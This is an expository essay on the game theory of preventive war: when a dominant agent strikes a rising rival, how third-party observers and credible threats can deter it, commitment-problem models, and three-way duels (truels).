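# Destroying Rising Rivals Early, and Whether Observers Can Deter It

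## What an early strike on a rival is, and what an observer changes

An early strike on a rival is an attack that a strong agent makes on a weaker one because it expects the weaker one to become strong. Most of the theory comes from the study of war, so the agents are usually states, but the reasoning applies to any two parties whose relative power is changing. The *dominant agent* is stronger now and could destroy the *rising rival*, which is weaker but likely to gain power. While it is still stronger, the dominant agent can destroy the rival, try to negotiate a bargain that will hold once the rival is strong, or leave it alone and accept the risk.

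Dominant agents often don't strike rising rivals early. Levy points out in *Preventive War* that Britain did not fight to stop the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century, and that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, or later China, to keep them from building nuclear weapons. So something often outweighs the incentive to strike early, and one candidate is the reaction of third parties.

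An *observer* is a third party that may learn of a strike and respond to it. Some observers are also *bystanders*, meaning the attacker may strike them next. If the dominant agent expects observers to harm it enough in response, it does better to hold back, even when it could destroy the rival with little loss.

### Preventive and preemptive strikes

Levy sums up the motive for a *preventive strike* as "better now than later". The dominant agent sees its lead shrinking and fears that it will have less leverage in negotiations, face growing demands from its rival, and perhaps have to fight a war on worse terms. These fears motivate the strike more than whatever the two are currently quarrelling about.

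In a *preemptive strike*, the attacker believes that the other side is about to attack and wants to strike first. Levy notes that such an attacker does not want a war but thinks it has no choice, whereas a preventive attacker wants a war soon to avoid a worse one later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the United States Air Force, gives Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as the standard preemptive case, and Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preventive ones. In everyday usage, people conflate the two, as the Bush administration did in its 2002 National Security Strategy when it used "preemptive" for attacks on threats that were still some way off.

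Preemptive wars seem to be rare because, according to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, the advantage of striking first has to exceed the costs of war, which it seldom does. A preventive attacker has more at stake than who strikes first, because waiting may change the whole balance of strength. The two motives can also reinforce each other, since a rising rival that expects a preventive strike has a reason to preempt it.

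The distinction also matters to observers. RAND notes that international law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive ones, and that striking first does the attacker the most political harm when the threat does not look dire to outsiders. The prospect of that harm can determine whether a state strikes. In October 1973 Israel had considerable military reasons to hit Egypt first but, according to RAND, held back because of the political consequences.

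### When a strike pays

The dominant agent's choice comes down to one comparison. A strike pays when

G > C + p × L

where G is the gain from removing the rival, C is the cost of fighting, p is the probability that observers punish the attacker, and L is the loss they would impose. The product p × L is the *expected punishment*.

G is how much better a strike would be than the best alternative to striking, not all the harm that the rival might one day do. Levy lists several alternatives, including building up arms, finding allies, reviving the economy and containing the rival by other means. G is small if one of these would work nearly as well as a war. It is large when the coming shift in power is big and permanent, and when the rival looks likely to exploit it. A bargain might in principle be better for both sides than fighting, but it can fail because the rival would gain by breaking it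 once stronger, and may be unable to commit now to keeping it. This is called a *commitment problem*. G also has to include the chance that the strike fails. If removing the rival is worth 80 and the attack works half the time, G is 40.

The probability p hides a sequence of events, all of which have to happen before an attacker suffers anything:

- observers learn that a strike took place;
- they identify the attacker (*attribution* is the usual word for this);
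- they are able to hurt it;
- they choose to do so.

Suppose observers would learn of the strike with probability 0.9 and, if they did, would identify the attacker with probability 0.8. They are certainly strong enough to hurt it, and once they know whom to blame, they choose to act with probability 0.5. The probability that they punish the attacker is then p = 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.36. This multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

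To see how much each link matters, suppose the attacker loses 100 from being punished and 10 from fighting. These figures are invented, and only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Situation | Learn | Identify | Able | Choose | p | Gain above which a strike pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 46 |
| Attacker hard to identify | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 14.5 |
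| Observers reluctant | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.036 | 13.6 |
| Everything certain except willingness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 15 |

In the last row, observers see everything, know exactly who did it and have all the strength they need, but they deter much less than in the starting case. This is because p can't be higher than the lowest value in the chain, however high the others are.

In theory, a larger penalty can make up for a smaller probability of punishment, but in many cases this doesn't work in practice. If the attacker is hard to identify, observers would have to threaten a loss of 800 to restore the expected punishment of 36. Heavier punishments are usually more burdensome to inflict, and observers become less willing to inflict them. Schelling makes a similar point in *The Art of Commitment*, a work on threats between states, where he says tanks sent against rioters may fail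 to impress the crowd because the threat is too large.

An attacker can also try to weaken the chain. Levy's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders wanted a war to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that Russia would be blamed. Everyone would know about the war and who was fighting in it, but Germany's leaders hoped to influence the final link, the willingness of others to treat Germany as the guilty party.

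### Threats an observer would carry out

Willingness to punish is the hardest part of deterrence to establish, because punishing someone also harms the punisher. A threat is *credible* if its maker would still want to carry it out when the time came. Game theory has a precise test for this.

In a game with two moves, the dominant agent first strikes or holds back. If it strikes, an observer then punishes it or does nothing. Striking gives the dominant agent a net payoff of 30 if the observer does nothing and minus 70 if the observer punishes. Punishing lowers the observer's own payoff by 5 and brings it no benefit.

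An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. In one equilibrium of this game, the observer plans to punish any strike, so the dominant agent holds back. The dominant agent would lose by striking, and the observer loses nothing by planning a punishment it never has to carry out. But *backward induction*, which means solving a game from its last move to its first, shows that the observer would not carry out this plan. After a strike, the observer would get minus 5 from punishing and zero from doing nothing, so it would do nothing. The dominant agent foresees this and strikes. The economist Reinhard Selten turned this kind of test into a general theory in papers from 1965 and 1975. The University of Bonn's *Prof. em. Dr. Dr. h. c. mult. Reinhard Selten*, a summary of his work, credits those papers with eliminating many equilibria that rested on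 threats nobody would carry out.

Now suppose the observer is a bystander, and leaving the attacker unpunished exposes the observer to a later danger equivalent to a loss of 8. The observer loses only 5 by punishing, so it would punish a strike. This makes its threat credible without any new communication, and the dominant agent holds back.

Observers start from a weak position because the attack would fall on someone else. Schelling separates threats to defend one's own homeland, which hardly need stating, from threats to fight for somebody else, which a country has to work to make believable. He reports hearing French people doubt that American troops would defend France.

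Observers can make their threats more credible. Schelling's favourite device is to give up the option of backing down, like an army that burns the bridge behind it. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, groups the methods into reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs and manipulating risk. Reputation falls under future payoffs. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, argues that if a state fails to respond as it promised, others will doubt its later threats, and it may then suffer attacks that it can no longer deter. Even an observer with little stake in the victim therefore has some reason to act. The observer doesn't have to be the stronger party. Slantchev rejects the common claim that a credible threat must hurt its target more than it hurts whoever carries it out, and Schelling gives the example of pedestrians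 who stop trucks by walking in front of them.

### Why holding back has to be safer

Even if all the links hold and the dominant agent is sure that observers would punish a strike, it may still strike if it thinks they will act against it whether or not it does.

Myerson argues that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of the same punishment without one. In the running example, the dominant agent faces a 0.36 chance of punishment if it strikes. If it also sees a 0.30 chance that the same observers will attack it even if it does not strike, striking adds only 0.06 to its risk, and any gain above 16 is enough to justify the strike, down from 46. If the two probabilities are equal, the threat has no deterrent value, however severe the punishment.

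Schelling argues that the threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't". He adds that an enemy who expects to be attacked either way has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner. A threat without reassurance can therefore provoke the strike it was meant to prevent.

Some evidence for this comes from governments that faced threats. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion in nuclear disputes, draws on captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings in the 1990s. Iraq had destroyed its weapons programme, though it did not disclose everything, and its leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose defiance. Iran's behaviour in 2003 fits less well. The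 same work reports that Iran scaled back its weapons work under severe American threats, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Its concessions were partial, and some activity moved underground. This suggests that reassurance probably does not have to be complete, and that a severe enough threat can make up for some of what is missing.

These demands required a state to give something up, which is harder to achieve than getting it to refrain from acting. Schelling observes that a deterrent threat partly supplies its own reassurance, because each day the threatened party holds back and isn't attacked confirms the promise to spare it if it does.

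*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, argues that power makes threats more believable but promises of restraint less so, since a stronger party has less to stop it from coming back with further demands. In March 2018, the researchers asked 1,028 American respondents about an imagined confrontation with China, varying China's relative power and its record of restraint. Respondents found a more powerful China's threats more credible and its promises less credible, while a record of restraint made the promises more believable. Because the respondents were members of the public judging a fictional crisis, the result is at best suggestive of how governments decide. But it points to a tension in the chain above, since observers who build up enough force to punish a dominant agent also have enough to frighten it.

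Myerson suggests that neutral judges can ease this problem. An agent that holds back has more reason to feel safe if outsiders whom the observers do not control will reliably condemn an unprovoked punishment.

### How a strike can defeat its own purpose

People call an early strike "self-defeating" for largely unrelated reasons. The chain of links describes one of them, *punishment*, in which the strike removes the rival but observers then impose a loss on the attacker that exceeds the gain.

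A strike can also go unpunished and still leave the attacker worse off, because the survivors conclude that they are next and join forces. They may not care about the victim or want to punish anyone. They are acting on their guess about the attacker's intentions, which the attacker can partly influence. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Bismarck, who after defeating Austria and France took no Austrian territory and bound Germany into a series of treaties, which delayed an alliance between France and Russia for several decades. The attacker may also be weak when it faces such a coalition. Levy notes that a preventive war weakens whoever starts it, and that this is more dangerous among several comparable powers than when two are much stronger than the rest.

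The *target may also survive and rearm*, even if no observer does anything. If the rival can rebuild within a few years, Levy argues, the benefit of a strike may be too short-lived to be worth the risk, and the attacker then faces an enemy with a new grievance.

These distinctions matter when an attacker hides its identity, because others then don't know whom to punish. Secrecy protects the attacker less against frightened survivors, who may arm against every plausible culprit, and not at all against a target that is already rebuilding. Levy quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death", but a strike might also frighten other would-be challengers into staying weak. Levy said nobody had yet investigated when a strike does this and when it leads them to arm instead.

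## Two states and a shift in power

The dominant agent's best alternative to a strike is usually a deal with its rival, but a commitment problem can prevent one. The standard account comes from political science research on wars between states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) set out the model, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalised it. The model has only two players. The dominant agent is the *declining state*, because its lead is about to shrink, and its rival is the *rising state*. Observers are added later.

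### Why a deal should exist

Fearon starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources. Whatever the outcome of a war between two states, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand and avoid those losses. So an explanation of a war has to show what kept the two sides from making a deal they both preferred, not just that the attacker expected to gain.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The stronger one would win a war with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. The stronger state can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war and the weaker one 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. Any split that gives the stronger state between 0.8 and 1 leaves both at least as well off as a war would.

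Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, are hard to split. Fearon thought this could in principle cause a war, though he doubted that it often does. Powell argues that it is never the real obstacle to a settlement. A war over an indivisible prize is in effect a destructive lottery, and both states would be better off drawing lots with the same odds. The obstacle is that the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

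Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states hide how strong or how determined they are. Powell thinks this explains some wars poorly. Before going to war in 1939, Britain became more willing to fight as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. If uncertainty about his aims had caused the war, learning more should have led to a settlement. A war like this needs an explanation that works even when neither side is uncertain about the other.

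### A two-period example

The two states now divide a prize of 1 in each of two periods. A war in period one settles who gets both prizes. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.9 in period one but only 0.3 in period two, and any war it fights reduces its payoff by 0.1. In period two the rising state makes a single offer, and the declining state can accept it or go to war.

Backward induction starts from period two, when the declining state could get 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 by fighting. It will therefore accept an offer of 0.2, and the rising state has no reason to offer more. In period one, the declining state can get 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7 by fighting. In return for peace, the rising state can give it at most the whole first prize and then 0.2 in period two, a total of 1.2, so the declining state fights.

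A better deal exists for both states. If war also costs the rising state 0.1, it can expect only 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war in period one. It would rather give up the first prize and 0.7 of the second than fight. That would leave the declining state with 1.7, as much as it expects from war, and the rising state with 0.3. But in period two the rising state can keep 0.8 of the second prize instead of 0.3, and both states know this from the start.

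The declining state attacks because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept". It doesn't fear a later attack, since no war would happen in period two. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. An Iraq that dominated the oil market would have had a great deal of bargaining power over the United States, even though nobody expected Iraq to invade it. He also points out that the rising state doesn't have to be aggressive or secretive for the declining state to attack. In 1914 Russia might have wished to promise Austria that it would not press too hard in the Balkans once its army had grown. Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

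Raising the cost of war does little to prevent it in this example. If the cost to the declining state doubles to 0.2, war yields 1.6. But the higher cost also weakens its threat to fight later, so it will settle for 0.1 in period two. Peace then yields 1.1, and the gap is still 0.5. The declining state will accept peace only if war costs it 0.8 or more. The size of the shift in power matters much more. At the original cost of 0.1, if the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.8, the rising state would have to offer it 0.7 in period two, and peace would be worth as much as war.

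### The general conditions for war

In Fearon's own model there is no last period. The rising state's chance of winning starts at p₁, rises to p₂ in the next period and stays there. Both states value a payoff in the next period at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, and war costs the declining state c, once. The declining state attacks at the start if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

If δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.1 and c = 1, so that a war costs as much as one period's prize, the declining state attacks if p₂ will be above about 0.12. Such a small shift is enough because the loss recurs in every later period, and a rival that starts so weak has little to give up in the first period.

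That result depends partly on how Fearon models the cost of war. Powell notes, about a related model, that a one-time cost becomes negligible relative to an endless stream of prizes if the states care enough about the future. He prefers to assume that war destroys a fraction d of every future prize. Very patient states then fight if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. Δ must exceed about 0.11 if war destroys a tenth of each prize, and 0.5 if it destroys a third.

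Powell also gives a more general condition, which covers coups and civil wars as well. Let M₁ be what the rising state can secure for itself by fighting, M₂ what the declining state can secure, and B the value of all present and future prizes. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side is the growth in the rising state's power from one period to the next, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the two-period example, with a war cost of 0.1 on each side and no discounting, the left side is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the right side is 2 − (0.1 + 1.7) = 0.2.

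Under this condition, war would happen in the example even if the declining state, rather than the rising state, made the last offer. The declining state could then claim 0.4 of the second prize and leave the rising state the 0.6 it could get by fighting. Peace would give the declining state 1.4, which is still less than the 1.7 from war.

Powell finds the same mechanism behind preemptive strikes. If whoever attacks first is more likely to win, a state that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to attack first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. He also describes a route to war that needs no such shift. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a war that removed the rival might be cheaper in the long run, so expensive containment raises G. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might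 drive the United States to war.

### Adding observers to the example

Fearon writes that the rising state's promise fails "without some third party capable of guaranteeing agreements". An observer could guarantee the agreement or threaten the attacker instead, and the example shows how much each option would require.

Suppose observers would punish an attack in period one but ignore a war in period two. The declining state gains 0.5 by attacking, so an expected punishment of 0.5 would cancel that gain. If observers punish with probability 0.36, as in the starting case of the earlier table, they would have to inflict a loss of about 1.4, more than a whole period's prize.

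Real observers are unlikely to be so selective. If they object to aggression in general, they will punish the declining state whenever it attacks, which changes the bargain in period two. The declining state gets 0.2 in that period only because it could fight instead. Once the expected punishment reaches 0.2, the declining state would no longer fight, so the rising state offers it nothing and peace is worth only 1. The expected punishment then has to be 0.7 to bring the value of attacking in period one down to 1 as well.

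| What observers do | Attack in period one yields | Best peace yields | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.2 | War |
| Punish only an attack in period one, expected loss 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Peace, just |
| Punish any attack by the declining state, expected loss 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | War |
| Punish any attack by the declining state, expected loss 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Peace, just |
| Guarantee the declining state 0.7 of the second prize | 1.7 | 1.7 | Peace, just |

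In the comparison G > C + p × L, the cost C is 0.1 throughout. The gain G is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 when observers punish only an early attack, but 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 when they punish any attack. A threat to punish any attack can therefore increase what the dominant agent gains by striking early, because it also leaves that agent defenceless in later bargaining.

Under the guarantee, the rising state could break the deal in period two and keep 0.8 of the second prize instead of 0.3, so observers would have to threaten it with an expected loss of 0.5. That is less than the 0.7 they need against the declining state, but the rising state would be strong by then and might be harder to hurt.

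Fearon mentions that the declining state could remedy the problem without observers by committing itself to fight in period two unless it gets its old share. In the example, this works only if war would cost the rising state at least 0.4. Otherwise the rising state would rather fight than settle for 0.3 of the second prize.

Punishment beyond the minimum also changes who benefits from the peace. If observers threaten an expected loss of 0.8 for an attack in period one and ignore later wars, attacking yields only 0.9. The rising state can then keep the peace by handing over 0.7 of the first prize instead of all of it.

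The example relies on several assumptions. Both states know the odds, weigh the two periods equally and care only about their average payoff. A war ends the dispute for good, and punishment does not affect who wins the war. The rising state can hand over the whole first-period prize. The shift in power is certain and happens all at once, and neither state can change it. Later researchers have dropped most of the assumptions about the shift.

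### Slow shifts

Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, models shifts in power that can last any number of periods. He finds that war occurs under a broader set of conditions than in earlier models, and that a relatively slow but persistent shift can cause war.

Suppose two states are competing for a prize worth 1 a year for ever. Both discount the future by 1 per cent a year, so the prize is worth 100 today. War destroys a tenth of it, leaving 90. The declining state's chance of winning is 0.9 now and falls by 0.02 a year until it reaches 0.5 after twenty years. If it fights now, it can expect 0.9 × 90 = 81.

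No single year's shift is large enough to cause a war, but the shifts over twenty years together are. If the decline stopped after one year, the rising state could easily prevent a war by giving up the first year's prize and then keeping only the 10.8 that it could secure by fighting. That would leave the declining state with about 89. When the decline lasts twenty years, the declining state would get about 63 even if the rising state gave up every prize until the shift was over (prizes worth about 18 today) and then kept only what it could secure by fighting.

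The temptation to attack lasts a long time, which makes it harder for observers to deter. In these figures, the declining state would still gain by attacking in year twelve, so observers would have to keep their threat believable for more than a decade, probably through several changes of government.

### Why the rising state does not limit itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state doesn't reassure the declining state by giving up some of its future strength. His basic model is close to the two-period example. With no discounting, the declining state attacks if its rival's chance of winning will more than double. Chadefaux then lets the two states negotiate over the prize and over weapons and other sources of power, and proves that they never fight, however large or rapid the shift would have been.

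In the example, the rising state would have to limit its later chance of winning to 0.2 instead of letting it reach 0.7. The declining state could then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting in period two, so the rising state would have to offer it 0.7. Observers had to guarantee this share before, but now the rising state has its own reason to offer it, because it keeps 0.3 instead of the 0.1 it would get from a war.

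States sometimes limit themselves in this way. Chadefaux mentions that on 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres along the whole border with Germany. Fearon sees the same logic in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it.

If Chadefaux is right, a shift in power can't fully explain a war. Something must also have made negotiating over power impossible or too damaging. The obstacles he names are third parties, domestic politics and the other uses that sources of power often have. His proof assumes at first that weapons are worth nothing except in war, but farmland and factories also produce wealth, so a state loses more by giving them up. A state that scraps its tanks to reassure one neighbour also has fewer left to face another,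 so third parties may make peace harder even if they have no quarrel with either side.

Giving up a source of power also shifts the balance, so a concession can cause the problem it was meant to solve. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the result was a war both sides had wanted to avoid.

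### Arming in the open and in secret

Fearon and Powell treat the shift in power as outside the two states' control, as when one economy grows faster than the other. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid shifts come from a state choosing to arm when it could have chosen not to.

Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that new weapons take years to build, so a declining state that can see the work going on can attack before they are ready. The rising state knows this and doesn't start building. When arming is fully visible, the threat of preventive war therefore prevents the shift in power without a war.

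The two-period example gives the same answer. If the rising state doesn't arm, the odds stay at 0.9, and the declining state will accept 0.9 of the first prize and 0.8 of the second, leaving the rising state 0.3 in total. If the rising state arms openly, it provokes a war and can expect only 0.1, so it does better not to arm. But if it could arm in secret, it would get 0.1 in period one and 0.8 in period two, or 0.9 in total.

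Because secret arming is tempting, the declining state has reason to be suspicious. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that its rival is secretly arming, and nothing happens to change its mind. Even if it receives the whole first prize, it can expect only 1 + 0.8 − 0.6q from peace. This falls below 1.7 once q is above one in six, so the declining state would attack even though its rival was most likely not arming.

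Debs and Monteiro conclude that preventive wars over arming require uncertainty, and they apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which targeted a weapons programme that did not exist. A comment under Kocher's article quotes the political scientist David Lake's objection that everyone in the Bush administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing such weapons. If so, the leaders who chose war didn't feel uncertain. The objection is weaker if the model only requires that Iraq's decisions were hard to see from outside, since false confidence also depends on that. But it still suggests that better evidence would not necessarily have changed the leaders' minds.

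The threat of a preventive strike keeps the rising state from arming, and observers who punish such strikes weaken that threat. Suppose they impose an expected loss of 0.5 for an attack in period one and ignore later wars. The rising state can now arm openly and get 0.8 instead of 0.3, while the declining state gets 1.2 instead of 1.7. There would have been no shift and no war without the observers, but peace now depends on their threat remaining believable after the rising state has begun to arm. An observer that could reliably establish whether the rising state was arming would do more good without having to threaten anyone.

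States may also be unsure whether their interests conflict. In a later model of this situation, *Hedging for Better Bets*, the declining state responds to a rival's rise with limited containment short of war. A hostile rival then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so the declining state can trust friendly behaviour more. In this model, that keeps the declining state from attacking even when the shift in power is large, unless it knows that the rival's goals are incompatible with its own.

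### Muskets in New Zealand

Some shifts in power depend on luck. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) study the unpredictable spread of a new weapon. In each period of their model, two groups bargain, and then chance determines whether either acquires the weapon. One group may get it, then the other, so power can shift in both directions.

Bas and Coe find that when one side already has the weapon, war is more likely if the expected shift is large, likely and lasting. The one-in-six threshold from the example also applies here if q is the chance that the rival gets the weapon before period two. Because the decision depends on expectations, a state may attack to prevent a shift that would never have come, or hold back and then suffer a large one.

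War can also break out when neither side has the weapon, and is more likely if one of them has a better chance of getting it or if both expect a war as soon as one does. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears only a bad peace, because power shifts in one direction and no later war would follow. Bas and Coe argue instead that when either side may gain the advantage, fear of a future war becomes a rational reason to fight now.

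Bas and Coe's main historical example is the Musket Wars among Maori tribes in early nineteenth-century New Zealand. European ships brought firearms and traded them cheaply for goods that the Maori had in abundance. Nobody could predict where the next ship would land or stop the nearest tribe from buying guns. Early in the wars, tribes that had just acquired muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that these attacks were preventive, because the attackers' advantage would last only until a ship reached their neighbours.

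The model fits this case well, but so does a simpler explanation. A tribe with muskets might attack one without them just because it would win easily, even if the other tribe was never going to get any. Knowing whether tribes attacked sooner when a neighbour was about to gain access to guns would help tell the two motives apart. Bas and Coe offer the wars as an illustration of their model, and the wars serve that purpose better than they test it.

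The outsiders here supplied the weapons that upset the balance of power, rather than punishing attackers or guaranteeing deals. Bas and Coe conclude more broadly that competition between major powers can unintentionally cause wars elsewhere.

### Evidence from many pairs of states

Historians disagree about how often preventive motives cause wars. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon thinks that in 1914 the preventive motive mainly made German leaders more willing to risk a war, because at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

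The theory is difficult to test statistically because it is about what leaders expect, whereas the usual data record how strong states actually were. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model that predicts states' future power and used its predictions to stand in for leaders' expectations. They found that when one state's expected future chance of winning a war against another went up, the other state became more likely to start a war against it, as the theory predicts.

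The predictions are still the researchers' own, and leaders at the time may have expected something else. The result also can't settle how well observers deter attacks. If a state wanted to strike a rising rival but held back for fear of outsiders, a record of who started wars would look the same as if it had never wanted to strike.

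## Three or more armed rivals

The two-period example assumed that observers outside the dispute would punish an attack. Among three or more armed rivals, everyone is part of the dispute, and destroying one rival leaves the others with their weapons. Any of them may then turn on the attacker to protect itself. An attacker may therefore hold back for fear of being attacked next, even though nobody has threatened it.

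### The three-person duel

The logic is easiest to see in a shooting puzzle called a *truel*, a duel with three people. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams surveyed its many versions in *The Truel* (1997). Carter (1997) gave readers a version in which Red hits his target one time in three, Black two times in three, and Blue every time. They take turns in that order, with unlimited ammunition, until only one is alive. Each knows how well the others shoot and may miss on purpose.

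The calculation starts from the duel that follows once one man is dead. A man who hits with probability x shoots first against one who hits with probability y. He may win with his first shot, and if both then miss he is back where he started. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, derives his chance of winning from this:

f(x, y) = x / (x + y − xy)

If Red shoots first, his chance of winning is 3/7 against Black and 1/3 against Blue. That chance drops to 1/7 if Black shoots first and to zero if Blue does.

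If both opponents are alive on Blue's turn, he shoots Black. He then faces one shot from Red, which he has a two-in-three chance of surviving. If he shot Red instead, he would face a shot from Black, with only a one-in-three chance of surviving it. Black can work out that he will be dead before his next turn unless he kills Blue now, so he aims at Blue.

Red shoots before either of them, and his best move is to fire into the air. Black then hits Blue with probability 2/3, which gives Red the first shot in a duel with Black. If Black misses, Blue kills him and Red gets one shot at Blue. The chances of survival are:

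- Red: 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63
- Black: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63
- Blue: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63

Blue, the perfect shot, does worst because Black has to shoot at him first. If Red aims at Blue and hits, Black has the next shot and Red's chance drops to 1/7. If Red misses, his chance is 25/63, the same as if he had fired into the air. Aiming at Blue therefore gives Red an overall chance of 1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189.

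| Red's first shot | Red survives | Black survives | Blue survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 25/63 (0.40) | 24/63 (0.38) | 14/63 (0.22) |
| At Blue | 59/189 (0.31) | 102/189 (0.54) | 28/189 (0.15) |
| At Black | 50/189 (0.26) | 48/189 (0.25) | 91/189 (0.48) |

So Red is much better off missing Blue than hitting him. If Red hits Blue, Black gets most of the benefit, because he is rid of his most dangerous opponent without using a shot. Red becomes Black's only remaining target, and Black shoots next.

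### When the strongest does best

Blue's bad result depends on Black shooting before him. If Blue shoots before Black, he kills Black, and his chance of survival rises to 2/3, with Red surviving the other 1/3 of the time. Blue knows Red will shoot back, but this doesn't deter him, because sparing Black would be more dangerous than facing Red.

Small changes to the rules can therefore reverse the ranking. In a version from Kinnaird's 1946 puzzle collection, which Ferguson also analyses, the players draw lots for the order before the first shot. The economist Martin Shubik proposed another version in 1954, in which they draw lots before every shot. A weak player can then no longer count on shooting first in the final duel, so he does better to shoot at the strongest than to waste his turn. With the hit rates from the puzzle, the chances are:

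| Rule | Red | Black | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then Black, then Blue | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Blue shoots before Black | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Lots drawn once, for the whole order | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Lots drawn before every shot | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

In Shubik's version, Blue and Black are equally likely to die first, because Red and Black together hit Blue as often as Blue hits Black. Blue then usually beats Red. But the outcome depends on the hit rates as well as the rules. Ferguson reports that if the three players hit with probability 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their chances of winning Shubik's version are 0.370, 0.333 and 0.296 respectively, so the best shot is again the least likely to win.

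The stronger players can also do better by cooperating without an agreement. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* studies a game in which the sole survivor wins a prize, but nobody wins anything if all the players pass in a row. When the two stronger players move before the weakest and both pass, the weakest has to shoot at one of them, because nobody would win if he passed too. He chooses his target at random. The strongest player keeps passing as long as the middle one has not shot at him. In this equilibrium the strongest survives most often. The same game also has the usual equilibrium, in which the two stronger players shoot at each other, so the rules alone don't determine who does best.

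Ferguson then lets the players choose how accurate to be before they play Shubik's version. They choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices. The first player picks 0.5, the second picks 1, and the third picks slightly less than 0.5 and wins most often, with probability 5/12. If the first player had picked 1, the others would have stayed just below him, and he would have won only about one time in six. A player who could become the strongest may therefore prefer not to. The danger here comes from all the weaker players, whereas in the two-state example the rising state refrained from arming openly because the dominant agent would attack. This result too depends on the order in which the players shoot. If they shoot in a fixed order starting with the least accurate, the last one to choose takes perfect accuracy and wins most often, with probability about 0.42.

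### When nobody shoots

In the puzzle, the men must fight until only one is left. In most real rivalries, all the parties could survive, so it is more relevant to ask when armed parties would leave each other alone.

*Truel in the Sun* (2020), an account of Kilgour and Brams's article, describes a game between three players who never miss, take turns, and have unlimited bullets. No player has a reason to kill another, because the remaining opponent would have the next shot. The fear of being killed next keeps all three safe, even if nobody makes a threat or promise.

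If each has only one bullet, the first player fires into the air. He is then harmless, so the other two target each other, and two people survive. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) describes an exception. It assumes that each player wants above all to survive, then wants as few opponents as possible to survive, and has one opponent he most wants dead. If both of the others most want the first player dead, firing into the air doesn't help him, because the third player will shoot him anyway. So he kills the opponent he most wants dead, and the other one then kills him. As in Schelling's point about reassurance, the first player shoots because holding back would not save him.

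A known last round also makes shooting more attractive. Whoever shoots last has no retaliation to fear, so he will kill someone if everybody is still alive, and the others have a reason to act before he can. Bossert and colleagues show that, with any fixed number of rounds, everyone holding fire throughout is never an equilibrium. With two or more rounds, if the players take turns, exactly one survives and all the shooting happens in the first two rounds. If they fire simultaneously, nobody survives.

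Who survives a truel, a duel among three players, can depend on a seemingly minor detail such as whether the number of rounds is odd or even. If the first player most wants the second dead, the second the third, and the third the first, then the third player survives when the number is even and the first when it is odd. Kilgour and Brams, in *Backward Induction is not Robust*, use truels to argue that reasoning back from the end of a game can be unreliable, because its result may depend on that detail and on whether the players know when the game will end.

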